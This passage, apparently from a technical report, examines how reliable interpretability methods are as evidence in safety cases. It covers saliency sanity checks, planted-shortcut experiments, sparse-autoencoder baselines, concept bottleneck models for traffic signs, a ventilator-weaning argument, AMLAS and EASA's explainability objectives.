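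The other cause is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of one such network, ResNet-34, its scores for 1,000 classes stayed correlated with the original scores. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. By their theorem, if one of two equally large groups of units is at least ten times as active as the other, the chance that the weaker group contributes more to the next unit under random weights is about 3% at most.

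They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map, but that a bigger change does not mean a better method.

The 2018 conclusion that guided backpropagation can't help with debugging a model was too broad, given the espresso result. But on those pictures, the maps were still no evidence of what the network had learned. They stayed the same even when no learned layer was left, and Binder and colleagues' second argument is much weaker in that case. The method may or may not behave the same way on other pictures.

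So the test result applies to a method used on a particular network and set of pictures, and a developer should run the test on the actual product. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts both tests to object detectors, so the aircraft company could run them. A photograph of one aircraft against plain sky has the same problem as a handwritten digit, and the company would learn more from pictures that also contain birds, clouds or buildings.

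A map that fails the randomisation test should not appear in the safety case as evidence of what the detector learned. Passing adds little evidence, though people still treat it as significant. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that its maps changed greatly under randomisation and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", although random dots would have changed just as much.

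### Shortcuts planted on purpose

An assessor has more reason to worry about a network that has learned the wrong thing than about one that has learned nothing. For *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they marked one class with a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background, which the network could use as a shortcut.

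To check whether a network had adopted the shortcut, they added the mark to pictures it had put in other classes and counted how often it switched to the marked class. They called a network flawed if it switched more than 85% of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for each of the three marks.

When a flawed network is given a marked picture, an ideal map would highlight only the mark. The table shows the similarity (SSIM) between the actual maps and this ideal for the hospital tag. The first number in each pair is for networks that relied on the tag, and the second for networks that ignored it.

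| Method | Bone age | Knee | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (gradient averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

A useful method would score high on the first number and low on the second. For dog breeds the two hardly differ, and the gradient maps were slightly closer to "only the tag matters" when the network was ignoring the tag than when it was using it. A map that highlights the tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. Guided backpropagation, which failed in 2018, came closest to the ideal in all three tasks when the tag was in use. Because these numbers are average similarities, a certifier can't turn them into error rates without a rule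 for when a map counts as an alarm.

The researchers also considered an analyst who does not know about the tag and sees only unmarked pictures. They compared the maps of flawed and normal networks on such pictures and concluded that the maps would not reveal the tag. This conclusion seems stronger than the numbers justify. Except for guided backpropagation, the similarities were between 0.32 and 0.42, mostly weak on the researchers' own scale, so the maps did differ. But an analyst could not tell from this difference that a hospital tag caused it, and in practice would have no normal network for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes a different measure for this situation and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts.

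TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers included them as concepts, and it was less prone to false alarms than the saliency maps. It was poor at detecting the blurred background even when they tested for it. When they tested only other concepts, the results for flawed and normal networks did not differ significantly, as one would expect from a method that tests only the concepts it is given.

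The third method estimates which training pictures most influenced a given answer. For all three shortcuts, when the test picture was marked, a flawed network's list contained more marked training pictures than a normal network's. The analyst still has to start from a marked picture. These lists are commonly scored by the share of top pictures from the same class as the test picture. A flaw can raise this score, and so make the network look more trustworthy, because the marked training pictures all belong to one class.

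Two hundred people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts.

| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Flawed network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Flawed network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
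| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each figure is a median. Without a warning, people who saw an explanation were a little more cautious about the flawed network than people who saw none, but their rating of 3 was the middle of the scale, not a clear rejection. Only people who got both a warning and TCAV results rejected the network.

For the aircraft company, the blurred background is probably the closest comparison. Like blur, a smooth sky is a quality of the whole background, with no object for a map to highlight. Saliency maps and TCAV both did badly on the blur, even when the analyst knew about it.

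### Sparse autoencoders and random baselines

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights, then checked whether the usual quality scores could at least distinguish the trained networks from the random ones.

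One score measures how well a feature can be described in words. A language model reads passages in which the feature is active and writes a description, then a language model uses the description to predict where else the feature is active. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were near chance only in a control that replaced each word's input with fresh noise every time the word appeared. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one.

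The overlap arises because even a random network processes the same word in a consistent way. An autoencoder can therefore learn a feature for a single word, and "active on this word" is an easy description to get right. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. The spread grew in later layers of the trained networks but tended to stay low in the random ones.

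Commenters in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, gave much the same explanation and blamed the scoring more than the autoencoders. One pointed to a 2023 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic trained an autoencoder on a small model with random weights. The autoencoder found many single-word features, and others that the company's researchers could not make much sense of. Heap and colleagues also don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing extra from trained networks, so the two sides are closer than the reaction suggested. Certifiers still have a problem, because a developer's report would probably cite the average score.

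Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the network trained and made parts of the autoencoder random. They also tested autoencoders on artificial 100-dimensional activations built from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of them active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and 99.9% in an easier version where every direction was equally common.

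Missing the rare directions is awkward for safety work, since a shortcut that matters only in unusual conditions might be one of them.

They compared ordinary autoencoders with three handicapped versions on a real language model, Gemma-2-2B. The first row below is for JumpReLU autoencoders, and the other rows are for BatchTopK autoencoders.

| Measure | Fully trained | Directions kept near a random start | Directions fixed at random | Triggers fixed at random |
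|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.88 | not stated | above 0.7 for about 30% of features |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.70 | not stated | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The paper's headline comparison relies heavily on the second column of numbers, but that baseline is less random than it sounds. Each direction only has to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point, so it can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature at right angles to that start. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The fully frozen versions are the fairer test. They did clearly worse at reproducing activations and editing facts, but almost as well at detecting concepts, probably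 because some of the 73,728 features will match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs".

Repeatability is a separate problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compared autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. An independent team that repeated a developer's analysis could therefore get a largely different list of features for the same network.

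### Qualifying an explanation tool

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and a standard analysis found activity that seemed to predict the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from that experiment and argues that researchers should treat explanations as statistical estimates. One of its proposals is to run the same analysis on the trained network and on B randomised copies, which gives a significance test:

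p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomised copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Developers could also randomise one block of layers, rotate a layer or use a partly trained network as the comparison. The paper calls comparison with random networks a low bar, because several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well and the test does not show which is right.

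For G3, random copies are also the wrong comparison. A detector that relies on the sky has learned something, so it would easily stand out from a random one. The company has to rule out a well-trained detector that relies on the wrong cue, and it needs planted flaws to measure how often an analysis misses one.

A trial of an explanation tool, comparable to aviation's tool qualification, might go as follows:

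1. Train one group of detectors on pictures where aircraft always appear against smooth sky, and another on pictures with varied backgrounds.
2. Repaint the backgrounds and measure how strongly each detector actually relies on the sky.
3. Fix the concept pictures, the layers and the rule for reaching a verdict.
4. Give the detectors to analysts who don't know which is which, and count the mistakes.

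A miss is a flawed detector that the analysis clears, and a false alarm is a sound one that it flags. Misses matter more for safety. If the analysts flag all 59 flawed detectors in a test, the company can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 flawed detectors without a miss. Suppose the analysis clears 90% of sound detectors and 5% of flawed ones. A sound detector is then 18 times as likely to be cleared as a flawed one, and an assessor who started at even odds should be about 95% confident that a cleared detector is sound.

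These rates would apply only to similar networks, pictures and flaws. The trial should also include detectors that rely moderately on the sky. The 2022 experiments left out everything between 10% and 85%, and a real product could easily fall in that range.

A more basic problem is that Step 2 needs a direct test of whether a detector relies on the sky. If the company can run that test on its product, the explanation tool adds little to the argument about sky. The tool would be most valuable for finding shortcuts that nobody has thought to test for, and a trial of that ability would have to hide many kinds of flaw from the analysts. The unwarned participants in the 2022 study were in roughly that position, and none of the three kinds of explanation led them to reject the flawed network.

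## Safety arguments that cite explanations: road-scene vision and ventilator weaning

Researchers have published safety arguments that use explanations as evidence. One, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS and two universities, concerns a network that recognizes traffic signs. Another, from the University of York and a hospital in Bradford, concerns a network that predicts when a patient can come off a ventilator. Both networks are research prototypes, but the arguments are detailed enough for a reader to check each step from explanation to claim.

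### Specifying a traffic sign

Costa de Araujo and colleagues consider a car that drives itself on a motorway and hands control to the driver when it detects a Roadwork sign. Missing the sign is the dangerous error, because the driver then gets no request to take over.

Their concept bottleneck model works in two stages:

c = g(x), y = f(c)

The network g turns a picture x into a list c of 43 yes-or-no answers about colours, border colours, shapes, numbers and symbols. A much smaller network f then names one of 43 signs. f receives only the list, so the final answer has to depend on it. The design therefore guarantees that the system uses these concepts, at least for the values in the list, whereas TCAV or a probe could only make that claim plausible.

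The researchers took an existing argument structure for machine learning and added concepts to four of its goals.

| Goal | What the concepts add |
|---|---|
| The specification has no dangerous gaps | A written list of concepts for every sign |
| The design can meet the safety requirements | A middle layer that engineers can inspect and constrain |
| Tests show the required performance | A separate requirement for each concept |
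| The system handles failures in operation | Rules that a monitor can check while the car drives |

An ordinary network would have two requirements for Roadwork signs, one for recall (the share of such signs it finds) and one for precision (the share of its "Roadwork" answers that are right). The concept model adds recall requirements for the white background, the red border, the triangle and the construction symbol. The researchers don't specify what scores would pass, so this is more a template for a safety argument than a finished one.

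### Accuracy and coherence

Concept models and ordinary networks were each trained 50 times on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. The concept models averaged 97.34% accuracy and the ordinary networks 99.06%, so the concept models made nearly three times as many mistakes. Their recall for Roadwork signs was about 2 percentage points lower. The best concept model missed only one Roadwork sign, but a safety case would still have to justify choosing a design that is usually less accurate at recognizing signs.

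In return, engineers can compare the concepts with the final answers:

| | All concepts right | At least one concept wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sign right | 12,288 | 57 |
| Sign wrong | 0 | 285 |

The researchers call this internal coherence and treat it as support for tracing the model's behaviour back to its specification. But each sign has its own list of concepts, so when all 43 answers are right, f receives one of only 43 possible inputs. The zero shows that f has learned a short lookup table, and it provides no information about how g arrives at "triangular".

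The researchers assigned concepts to each type of sign, not to each picture, so every Roadwork picture counts as white, red-bordered and triangular, even if something hides the border. A network could get all the concepts right by recognising the whole sign and then listing the concepts assigned to it. Requiring the construction symbol adds especially little, because only Roadwork signs carry it, so finding the symbol is almost the same test as finding the sign.

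One of the published mistakes hints at this. The model described a blurred "beware of ice" sign as blue and round with an arrow pointing down and to the right, which consistently describes a different sign, "keep right". Seven separate concept errors would be unlikely to match another real sign this well, although one picture is weak evidence. A better test would use signs that don't exist, such as a construction symbol on a round blue background. If g still reported a triangle, it would be inferring the shape from the symbol.

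Costa de Araujo and colleagues list correlated concepts as a threat to their method and acknowledge that g can still be considered a black box. They also expect more difficulty with pedestrians, who are harder to define by a list of features.

### Rules that miss the important mistake

The researchers propose five rules for use on the road. A sign must have exactly one main colour, exactly one shape, and at most one border colour, three numbers and three symbols. They also measure how serious a mistake is by counting the wrong concepts in each picture, a number called the Hamming distance. Their four published examples can be checked against both the rules and this measure.

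| True sign | Model's answer | Wrong concepts | Rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadwork | Yield | 1 | 0 |
| Beware of ice or snow | Keep right | 7 | 0 |
| Priority road | No entry | 3 | 2 |
| End of 80 km/h limit | End of 80 km/h limit | 1 | 0 |

The monitor would catch only the priority road sign. Missing the Roadwork sign is the most important error to avoid, but it breaks no rule and has the lowest distance a wrong concept list can have. The distance measures how badly the model misreads the picture, while a safety case must show what the car will do as a result.

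### Information that slips past the names

The main objection to concept bottleneck models is leakage. In many of them, g passes f scores between 0 and 1 instead of yes-or-no answers, and a score can contain more information than its name suggests. Suppose the company with the aircraft detector builds such a model, and the "wings" score is about 0.95 for aircraft against blue sky and about 0.80 for aircraft against hillsides. Both scores mean "wings present", but f can learn to treat anything above 0.9 as a sign of blue sky. The final answer then depends on the sky even though "sky" is not on the list of concepts.

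Costa de Araujo et al. cite studies by Mahinpei et al. and Margeloiu et al. that report such leakage. They also note that Koh et al., who introduced these models, got the best performance by passing on raw scores. Some later designs add hidden variables to hold the extra information. This reduces leakage into the named concepts, but part of the answer then comes from unnamed variables.

The Fraunhofer team instead rounds every score to 0 or 1, and thinks this may explain some of the lost accuracy. In the aircraft example, both "wings" scores become 1 and the difference disappears. The researchers slightly overstate the benefit when they say that rounding avoids leakage. They trained f on g's rounded predictions, including the wrong ones, so f could learn that a particular impossible combination of concepts usually means a particular sign. This may explain the 57 pictures with a wrong concept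 and a right answer, or f may tolerate an occasional error. Training f on the true concept labels would stop it from learning such associations.

Higher accuracy with raw scores doesn't prove leakage either. In *Towards Engineered Safe AI with Modular Concept Models*, Heidemann, Kurzidem and colleagues compared rounded and raw scores on the same traffic-sign benchmark, using three methods of predicting a sign from concepts.

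| Method | Accuracy with rounded scores | Accuracy with raw scores |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest match to each sign's list of concepts | 96.01% | 97.66% |
| Decision tree | 96.27% | 96.10% |
| Random forest | 96.53% | 97.04% |

Nearest match gained the most from raw scores. It is the only one of the three methods that involves no training, so it can't have learned a hidden code. It probably gained because a raw score distinguishes a doubtful concept from one that is clearly missing, which is a legitimate use of the information. The experiment was not designed to test for leakage and doesn't rule it out in the random forest.

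The aircraft company could test for leakage more directly by collecting pictures whose concept scores round to the same values and training a probe to predict the sky from the raw scores. If the probe succeeds, the scores contain information about the sky, and the company would then change the sky in the pictures to find out whether f uses that information. Even without leakage, g might recognise wings only against a blue sky, so the company would also need to test whether g's recognition of each concept depends on the sky.

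### One network per concept

Heidemann and colleagues go further and train a separate network for every concept, which makes repairs easier to contain. In their starting list of concepts, a Yield sign differed from most warning signs by only one concept, the symbol. They could find this weakness without training anything. If the model missed the symbol on a warning sign, the remaining concepts matched a Yield sign perfectly. The best Fraunhofer model missed its Roadwork sign in exactly this way.

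They split "triangular" into "pointing up" and "pointing down", which increased the difference between Yield and those warning signs from one concept to three. Randomly flipping up to 5% of the true concept labels then reduced recognition of Yield signs much less than it had before the split. Real errors are unlikely to be this random, since a blurred picture can affect several concepts at once.

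The repair also solves only part of the Roadwork problem. An upward triangle with no symbol is no longer closest to Yield, but it is equally close to a dozen or so warning signs, so the model still couldn't identify roadworks. Engineers could add a rule that an upward triangle must have a symbol, and have the car prompt the driver to take over when a sign breaks that rule. A list of concepts is useful here because it lets people reason about such failures before they happen.

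Separate networks also let the researchers improve weak concepts one at a time. Adding pictures from other countries raised balanced accuracy for the "attention" symbol from 91.05% to 95.52%, and the same method improved three other concepts. Accuracy on whole signs rose only from 97.66% to 97.83%. But the other 40 networks did not change, so a developer could keep their test results and retest only the four new networks and the complete system.

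### Rules over concepts in an ordinary network

A developer may not want to replace an accurate network with one that has a bottleneck. In *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, Schwalbe and Schels (2020) propose attaching concepts to an existing network. Their safety argument, designed for the road-vehicle functional safety standard ISO 26262, includes the goal that the network uses the correct concepts and relations, alongside goals for testing and robustness.

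They suggest five steps:

1. Choose concepts that matter for the task, such as "head" and "pedestrian".
2. Train a small model on the network's activations to detect each concept, and use the concepts as a vocabulary for rules.
3. Write rules, such as "a head usually belongs to a pedestrian".
4. Check the rules with software that can prove properties of networks.
5. If a rule fails, retrain the network with counterexamples or with a penalty for breaking the rule.

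Their experiment covered only part of step 2. They trained a network to recognise 15 types of traffic sign with 98.2% accuracy, then tried to locate the digits on speed-limit signs from its activations. For the digit "3", the overlap between predicted and true positions (IoU, as in network dissection) was 0.473 with one method of training the concept model, but 0.094 when they skipped a preliminary training stage. The network and the digit were the same both times, so a developer who got the lower figure could easily have concluded that the network did not represent the digit.

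In a later thesis, Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, applied the idea to object detectors and did check rules. Examples like "eyes usually belong to an obstacle" have exceptions, so she used fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. In one common version,

truth of "if eye, then pedestrian" = min(1, 1 − eye + pedestrian)

If the concept model gives "eye" a score of 0.9 and the detector gives "pedestrian" 0.2, the rule linking them has a truth value of only 0.3, and a monitor can raise an alarm. Schwalbe reports that such checks found a substantial number of errors.

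Unlike most of the other uses of concepts, this one doesn't depend on the detector using eyes to find pedestrians. The monitor needs only a presence claim and the rates of caught errors and false alarms, and a developer can measure both rates in ordinary testing. But the concept model and the detector share activations. If fog removes a pedestrian from the early layers, both scores may be close to 0, and the formula then gives a truth value of 1.

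A formal proof of a rule needs stronger support. The software would prove something about a direction in the activations, and the proof is about eyes only if that direction represents eyes. CAVs for the same concept can change with the example pictures used to compute them, so a valid proof might still concern the wrong property.

### Weaning patients from ventilators

The York argument deals with a different kind of explanation. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022), the network receives 25 named facts about an intensive-care patient, such as heart rate, age and ventilator settings. It predicts whether the patient will be ready in the next hour for extubation, the removal of the breathing tube. If the tube is removed too early, it may have to be put back urgently, and removing it too late prolongs the risk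 of complications such as pneumonia.

The explanations concern these inputs and the training data, not concepts inside the network. This avoids the hardest problem in concept analysis, which is finding the direction in a layer that stands for a concept such as "heart rate". Here, heart rate is a number in a table, and changing it is a well-defined test. The argument therefore shows how a safety case can include explanations, but it can't show that findings about internal concepts are reliable enough to include. The researchers mention TCAV only as an option for medical images.

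They chose a convolutional network because it had an AUC of 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression, the best of the simpler models they tested. They then used three explanation methods to support three claims.

| Claim | Explanation | Step from explanation to claim |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of trained model respects the safety requirement | Training patients who most influenced a prediction | Some patients made a prediction worse, so leaving out patients like them was right |
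| The model relies on valid clinical associations | Importance of each input | The most important inputs match medical knowledge |
| The model is robust | Changes that would reverse a prediction | Several inputs had to change to reverse it |

#### Influential patients

The researchers were unsure whether to train on patients who had needed the breathing tube again within 48 hours, since doctors may have removed it too early. They trained one network with these patients and a second without them, then picked a test patient on whom the two disagreed. The second network correctly predicted that this patient should stay on the ventilator.

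To find out why, they estimated the influence of each training patient z on the test patient t:

influence = ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the network's error on one patient, ∇L is the gradient of that error with respect to the weights, and H contains the second derivatives of the total training error. A negative value means that giving z more weight would make the prediction for t worse. Three of the 15 most harmful training patients had needed the tube again, and among the most influential patients in this group, more were harmful than helpful. The researchers therefore excluded the whole group.

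That is weak evidence for a decision about the training data. It comes from one test patient, chosen because the networks disagreed. The figure of three out of 15 is also hard to interpret unless we know how common such patients were in the training set. Leaving them out may also remove the most useful examples of people who seem ready but are not. Comparing the two networks on many such patients would have addressed the safety question more directly.

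#### Important inputs

For the second claim, the researchers used DeepLIFT, which compares the activations for a patient with those for a reference input and divides the difference in output among the inputs. They averaged the results over all patients. The most important inputs were the patient's sedation level, the fraction of oxygen in the supplied air, the ventilator mode and two airway pressures. Ethnicity, gender and age scored close to zero. Doctors and a published weaning checklist supported the ranking.

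Agreement with doctors is reassuring, but it might arise because the network detects decisions they have already made. Doctors control the ventilator mode, and they may change it because they are preparing to remove the tube. A network that had learned to recognise these preparations would rank the inputs in much the same way as one that had learned to recognise a patient's readiness, so the ranking can't distinguish between the two. The first network would be much less useful as an adviser, because it would mostly be repeating the doctors' decisions.

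The low scores don't establish that age and ethnicity have no effect either. An input can matter little on average but a lot for a small group of patients, so the researchers would need to test the effect of age or ethnicity separately.

#### Changes that reverse a prediction

To assess robustness, the researchers used software that searches for counterfactuals, which are altered versions of a patient's data that change the network's answer. The network gave one 78-year-old patient a score of 0.93, where anything above 0.5 means staying on the ventilator. The software found three counterfactuals for this patient, with scores of 0.44, 0.17 and 0.36. Each changed at least five inputs, which the researchers take to show that the network is robust for this patient.

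The search shows that changing five inputs can reverse the answer, but it would take an exhaustive search or a proof to show that changing one or two can't. The examples may be more useful for review. In the first, the patient breathes faster and has less oxygen in the blood, neither of which would normally make a doctor more willing to remove the tube. The same example includes a successful breathing trial, which probably explains most of the change, but a reviewer could ask the developer to check.

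#### Valuable but not sufficient

Jia and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They mark the robustness claim as unfinished because it rests on one patient, and state that the evidence does not justify using the network in a hospital, which would often require clinical trials. They also give reasons for doubting explanations in general. Researchers have not agreed on how to evaluate explanation methods, and different evaluations have ranked the same methods differently. An explanation also describes what a model does without showing that the model should do it, so doctors have to make the final judgement.

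They still consider explanations valuable because doctors can't review a network's weights but can use their medical knowledge to object to a list of important inputs. Their argument also includes useful claims that the Fraunhofer one lacks, namely separate claims that feature importance and counterfactuals were each a reasonable choice of method. They support these claims with a list of the methods' theoretical advantages but no measured error rates.

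### Where AMLAS leaves room

AMLAS, the York method for building safety cases for machine learning, shows how such evidence might fit into a complete argument. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues introduced it in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), and Paterson and colleagues describe the more recent version. The six stages of AMLAS cover the scope of the argument, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment.

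Paterson and colleagues use a stop-sign detector as their example. It must detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of frames where the sign is within 80 metres. They turn this and two related requirements into a minimum score of 0.90 on a standard accuracy measure. The detector must also reach that score in rain, fog, glare and darkness, and with damaged or partly hidden signs.

This process does not require explanations. Interpretability appears in the training stage as one of several practical aims, and developers must show that pursuing it does not compromise safety. Evidence in the verification stage comes from tests and formal proofs. Paterson and colleagues call performance and robustness the minimum types of AMLAS safety requirement, and a developer may add others. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) is therefore slightly too narrow when it describes the requirements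 as always based on these two.

Related guidance encourages this. *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, a supplement for health services, calls for safety requirements on interpretability and explainability. Ward's *Interpretability requirements*, written for the York programme behind AMLAS, describes interpretability as one way to provide assurance. The University of York's *Interpretability techniques* gives a sample requirement that people can explain individual decisions well enough to identify the cause of an accident. A system could meet that requirement and still be unsafe, because the requirement concerns what investigators can learn after an accident.

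The evidence discussed so far would be used at different points in AMLAS. The Fraunhofer recall requirements for individual concepts are performance requirements, and would need only a minimum score. A proof of a rule over concepts would count as formal verification. Under AMLAS, developers have to justify that the property they have proved represents the intent of the safety requirement. For a rule over concepts, they would have to show as part of this justification that the direction called "eye" really represents eyes.

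For the aircraft detector, the claim about sky fits best as a robustness requirement. The company would add "background" to the list of conditions, next to rain and glare, and require the same detection rate over hillsides, forest, cloud and blue sky. Under AMLAS, verification data should also over-represent realistic cases likely to cause trouble, and a concept analysis could help find them.

### Explanations in nuclear safety

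Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, commissioned *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) from the safety consultancy Adelard. The report describes the same lack of traceability that is a problem in aviation, and expresses doubt that testing can make up for it. A model's output may change abruptly between two similar inputs, so correct outputs for both are weak evidence about the inputs between them.

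Justifying a computer system in the British nuclear sector has two parts. The developer demonstrates excellent production, and an independent assessment builds further confidence that the system is fit for its purpose. According to Adelard, AI models are often so complex that independent work on the trained model is limited to black-box testing. A concept analysis looks inside the model, so it could in principle add to the independent assessment.

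Adelard also points out that correcting one error in a trained model can change its behaviour on every input, so developers usually have to repeat all the testing. The separate concept networks of Heidemann and colleagues would reduce this retesting, at least for systems simple enough to divide that way.

The report also gives explanations a role during operation. Operators who are supposed to supervise an AI system need to be able to question its reasoning, its data and how it presents its results, or they may miss its errors. Adelard warns that an organisation may otherwise use the operator mainly as someone to blame. A concept model could help by showing the operator that it detected a triangle but no symbol. To use explanations this way, the developer would have to test whether they are correct and whether operators who have them catch more errors than operators who don't.

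## The European aviation regulator's explainability objectives

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft designs and equipment in the EU, so the company with the aircraft detector would need EASA's approval to sell it there. In March 2024, EASA published Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which lists objectives for companies seeking approval. Level 1 systems assist a person, as the detector would, and Level 2 systems share tasks with a person. The paper is not law, but according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA already uses these objectives when setting special conditions for individual products, so the first applicants have to address them.

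From July 2020 to May 2021, EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean studied a real counterpart to the invented detector, a neural network that spots other aircraft in camera images. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*. Their report is not binding advice either, but the concept paper refers applicants to it for examples of explanation methods.

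### Explanations for pilots and for engineers

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results. How much detail people need, and how quickly they need it, depends on their job. EASA therefore separates operational explainability, for end users such as pilots and air traffic controllers, from development and post-operations explainability, for engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators.

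An explanation that helps a pilot can be useless to a certifier. Daedalean's demonstration system shows the pilot an enlarged picture of whatever the network has detected, so the pilot can see at once whether it is an aircraft. Cima and colleagues consider this clear proof that a detection is correct. But a network that relied on blue sky would produce the same picture, so the picture doesn't show what triggered the detection. It also doesn't help when the network misses an aircraft. Cima and colleagues think misses may be both harder to explain and more dangerous than false alarms.

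Concept findings mainly interest engineers, certifiers and investigators. EASA expects to ask for development explanations at every AI level, and for more of them as a system becomes more critical.

### The nine objectives

The objectives for development and post-operations explainability are numbered EXP-01 to EXP-09. EXP-05 refers to the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which a system is meant to work. The examples in the last column are invented.

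| Objective | What the applicant should do | Example for the aircraft detector |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 | List the people other than end users who need explanations, with their roles and expertise | Company engineers, EASA staff, accident investigators |
| EXP-02 | Describe what each group needs explained | Whether detections depend on the aircraft or the sky |
| EXP-03 | Identify and document methods that satisfy those needs | TCAV, saliency maps, edited pictures |
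| EXP-04 | Make the system indicate how confident it is | "Aircraft, 90%" |
| EXP-05 | Monitor whether inputs stay within the ODD | A warning in thick haze |
| EXP-06 | Monitor whether outputs stay within performance limits | A flag on detections that jump across the frame |
| EXP-07 | Monitor whether confidence stays at the required level | A warning when confidence stays low |
| EXP-08 | Record what these three monitors report | A log of every warning |
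| EXP-09 | Record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards, and provide a way to retrieve it | Camera frames, detections and the pilot's actions |

Only the first three objectives are about understanding the network. A company can fulfil EXP-04 to EXP-08 without knowing which concepts its network uses, and it can check much of that work with ordinary measurements. For EXP-04, it can collect the detections the network gave 70% confidence and count how many are right. If about 70% are, and the proportions also match at other confidence levels, the confidence is calibrated. Cima and colleagues warn that modern networks are often badly calibrated, and describe a simple correction that rescales the scores. Good average calibration is not enough for the detector, because if nearly all the test pictures contain sky, the overall figures can look right while the network is far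 too confident in front of hillsides.

Concept analysis may be easiest to justify under EXP-09, because investigators have a particular failure to explain. EASA expects the records to let them reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident. They would not need recorded activations, because EASA's framework does not allow a network to keep learning in service. They could calculate the activations afterward by running the recorded frames through a copy of the network, provided the recorder had kept the frames intact. They could also repaint the background in the frame with the missed aircraft and check whether the network then detects the aircraft.

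For certification, EXP-02 and EXP-03 matter most. Under EXP-02, EASA gives an anticipated means of compliance, which is a way of meeting an objective that it expects to accept. Explanations should at least support three goals:

- Strengthening the link between input and output.
- Detecting residual bias in the trained model, or in the inference model that runs on the aircraft.
- Absence of unintended behaviours.

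These goals need very different amounts of evidence. To strengthen the link between input and output, the company has to show which properties of a picture drive the detections, which is a use claim. A method can help detect bias by finding one real fault, even if it misses others. The last goal requires an absence claim about all unintended behaviour, which is much broader than the claim that the detector ignores the sky. EASA's wording makes this a little less demanding, because an explanation only has to support the goal and can do so alongside tests and other evidence.

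### Which methods EASA has in mind

For EXP-03, EASA lists six types of method from CoDANN II, three that describe the network as a whole and three that describe how it reached a particular output. EASA calls the list illustrative because the methods apply mainly to image networks and EASA expects research and standards to change them. Cima and colleagues are less enthusiastic about the methods than one might expect from their place in the concept paper.

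| Method | How it works | What Cima and colleagues conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Filter visualisation | Displays a layer's filter weights as small pictures | Noisy filters may reveal too little training, but clean ones prove nothing |
| Generative methods | Create a picture that makes a chosen unit or class score as high as possible | May reveal a wrong cue, but the results vary and people tend to select the clearest |
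| Maximally activating inputs | Find the existing pictures that produce the highest values | Ordinary testing should already have caught any error found this way |
| Local approximation | Fits a simple model that imitates the network near one picture | Easier to understand, but accurate only near that picture |
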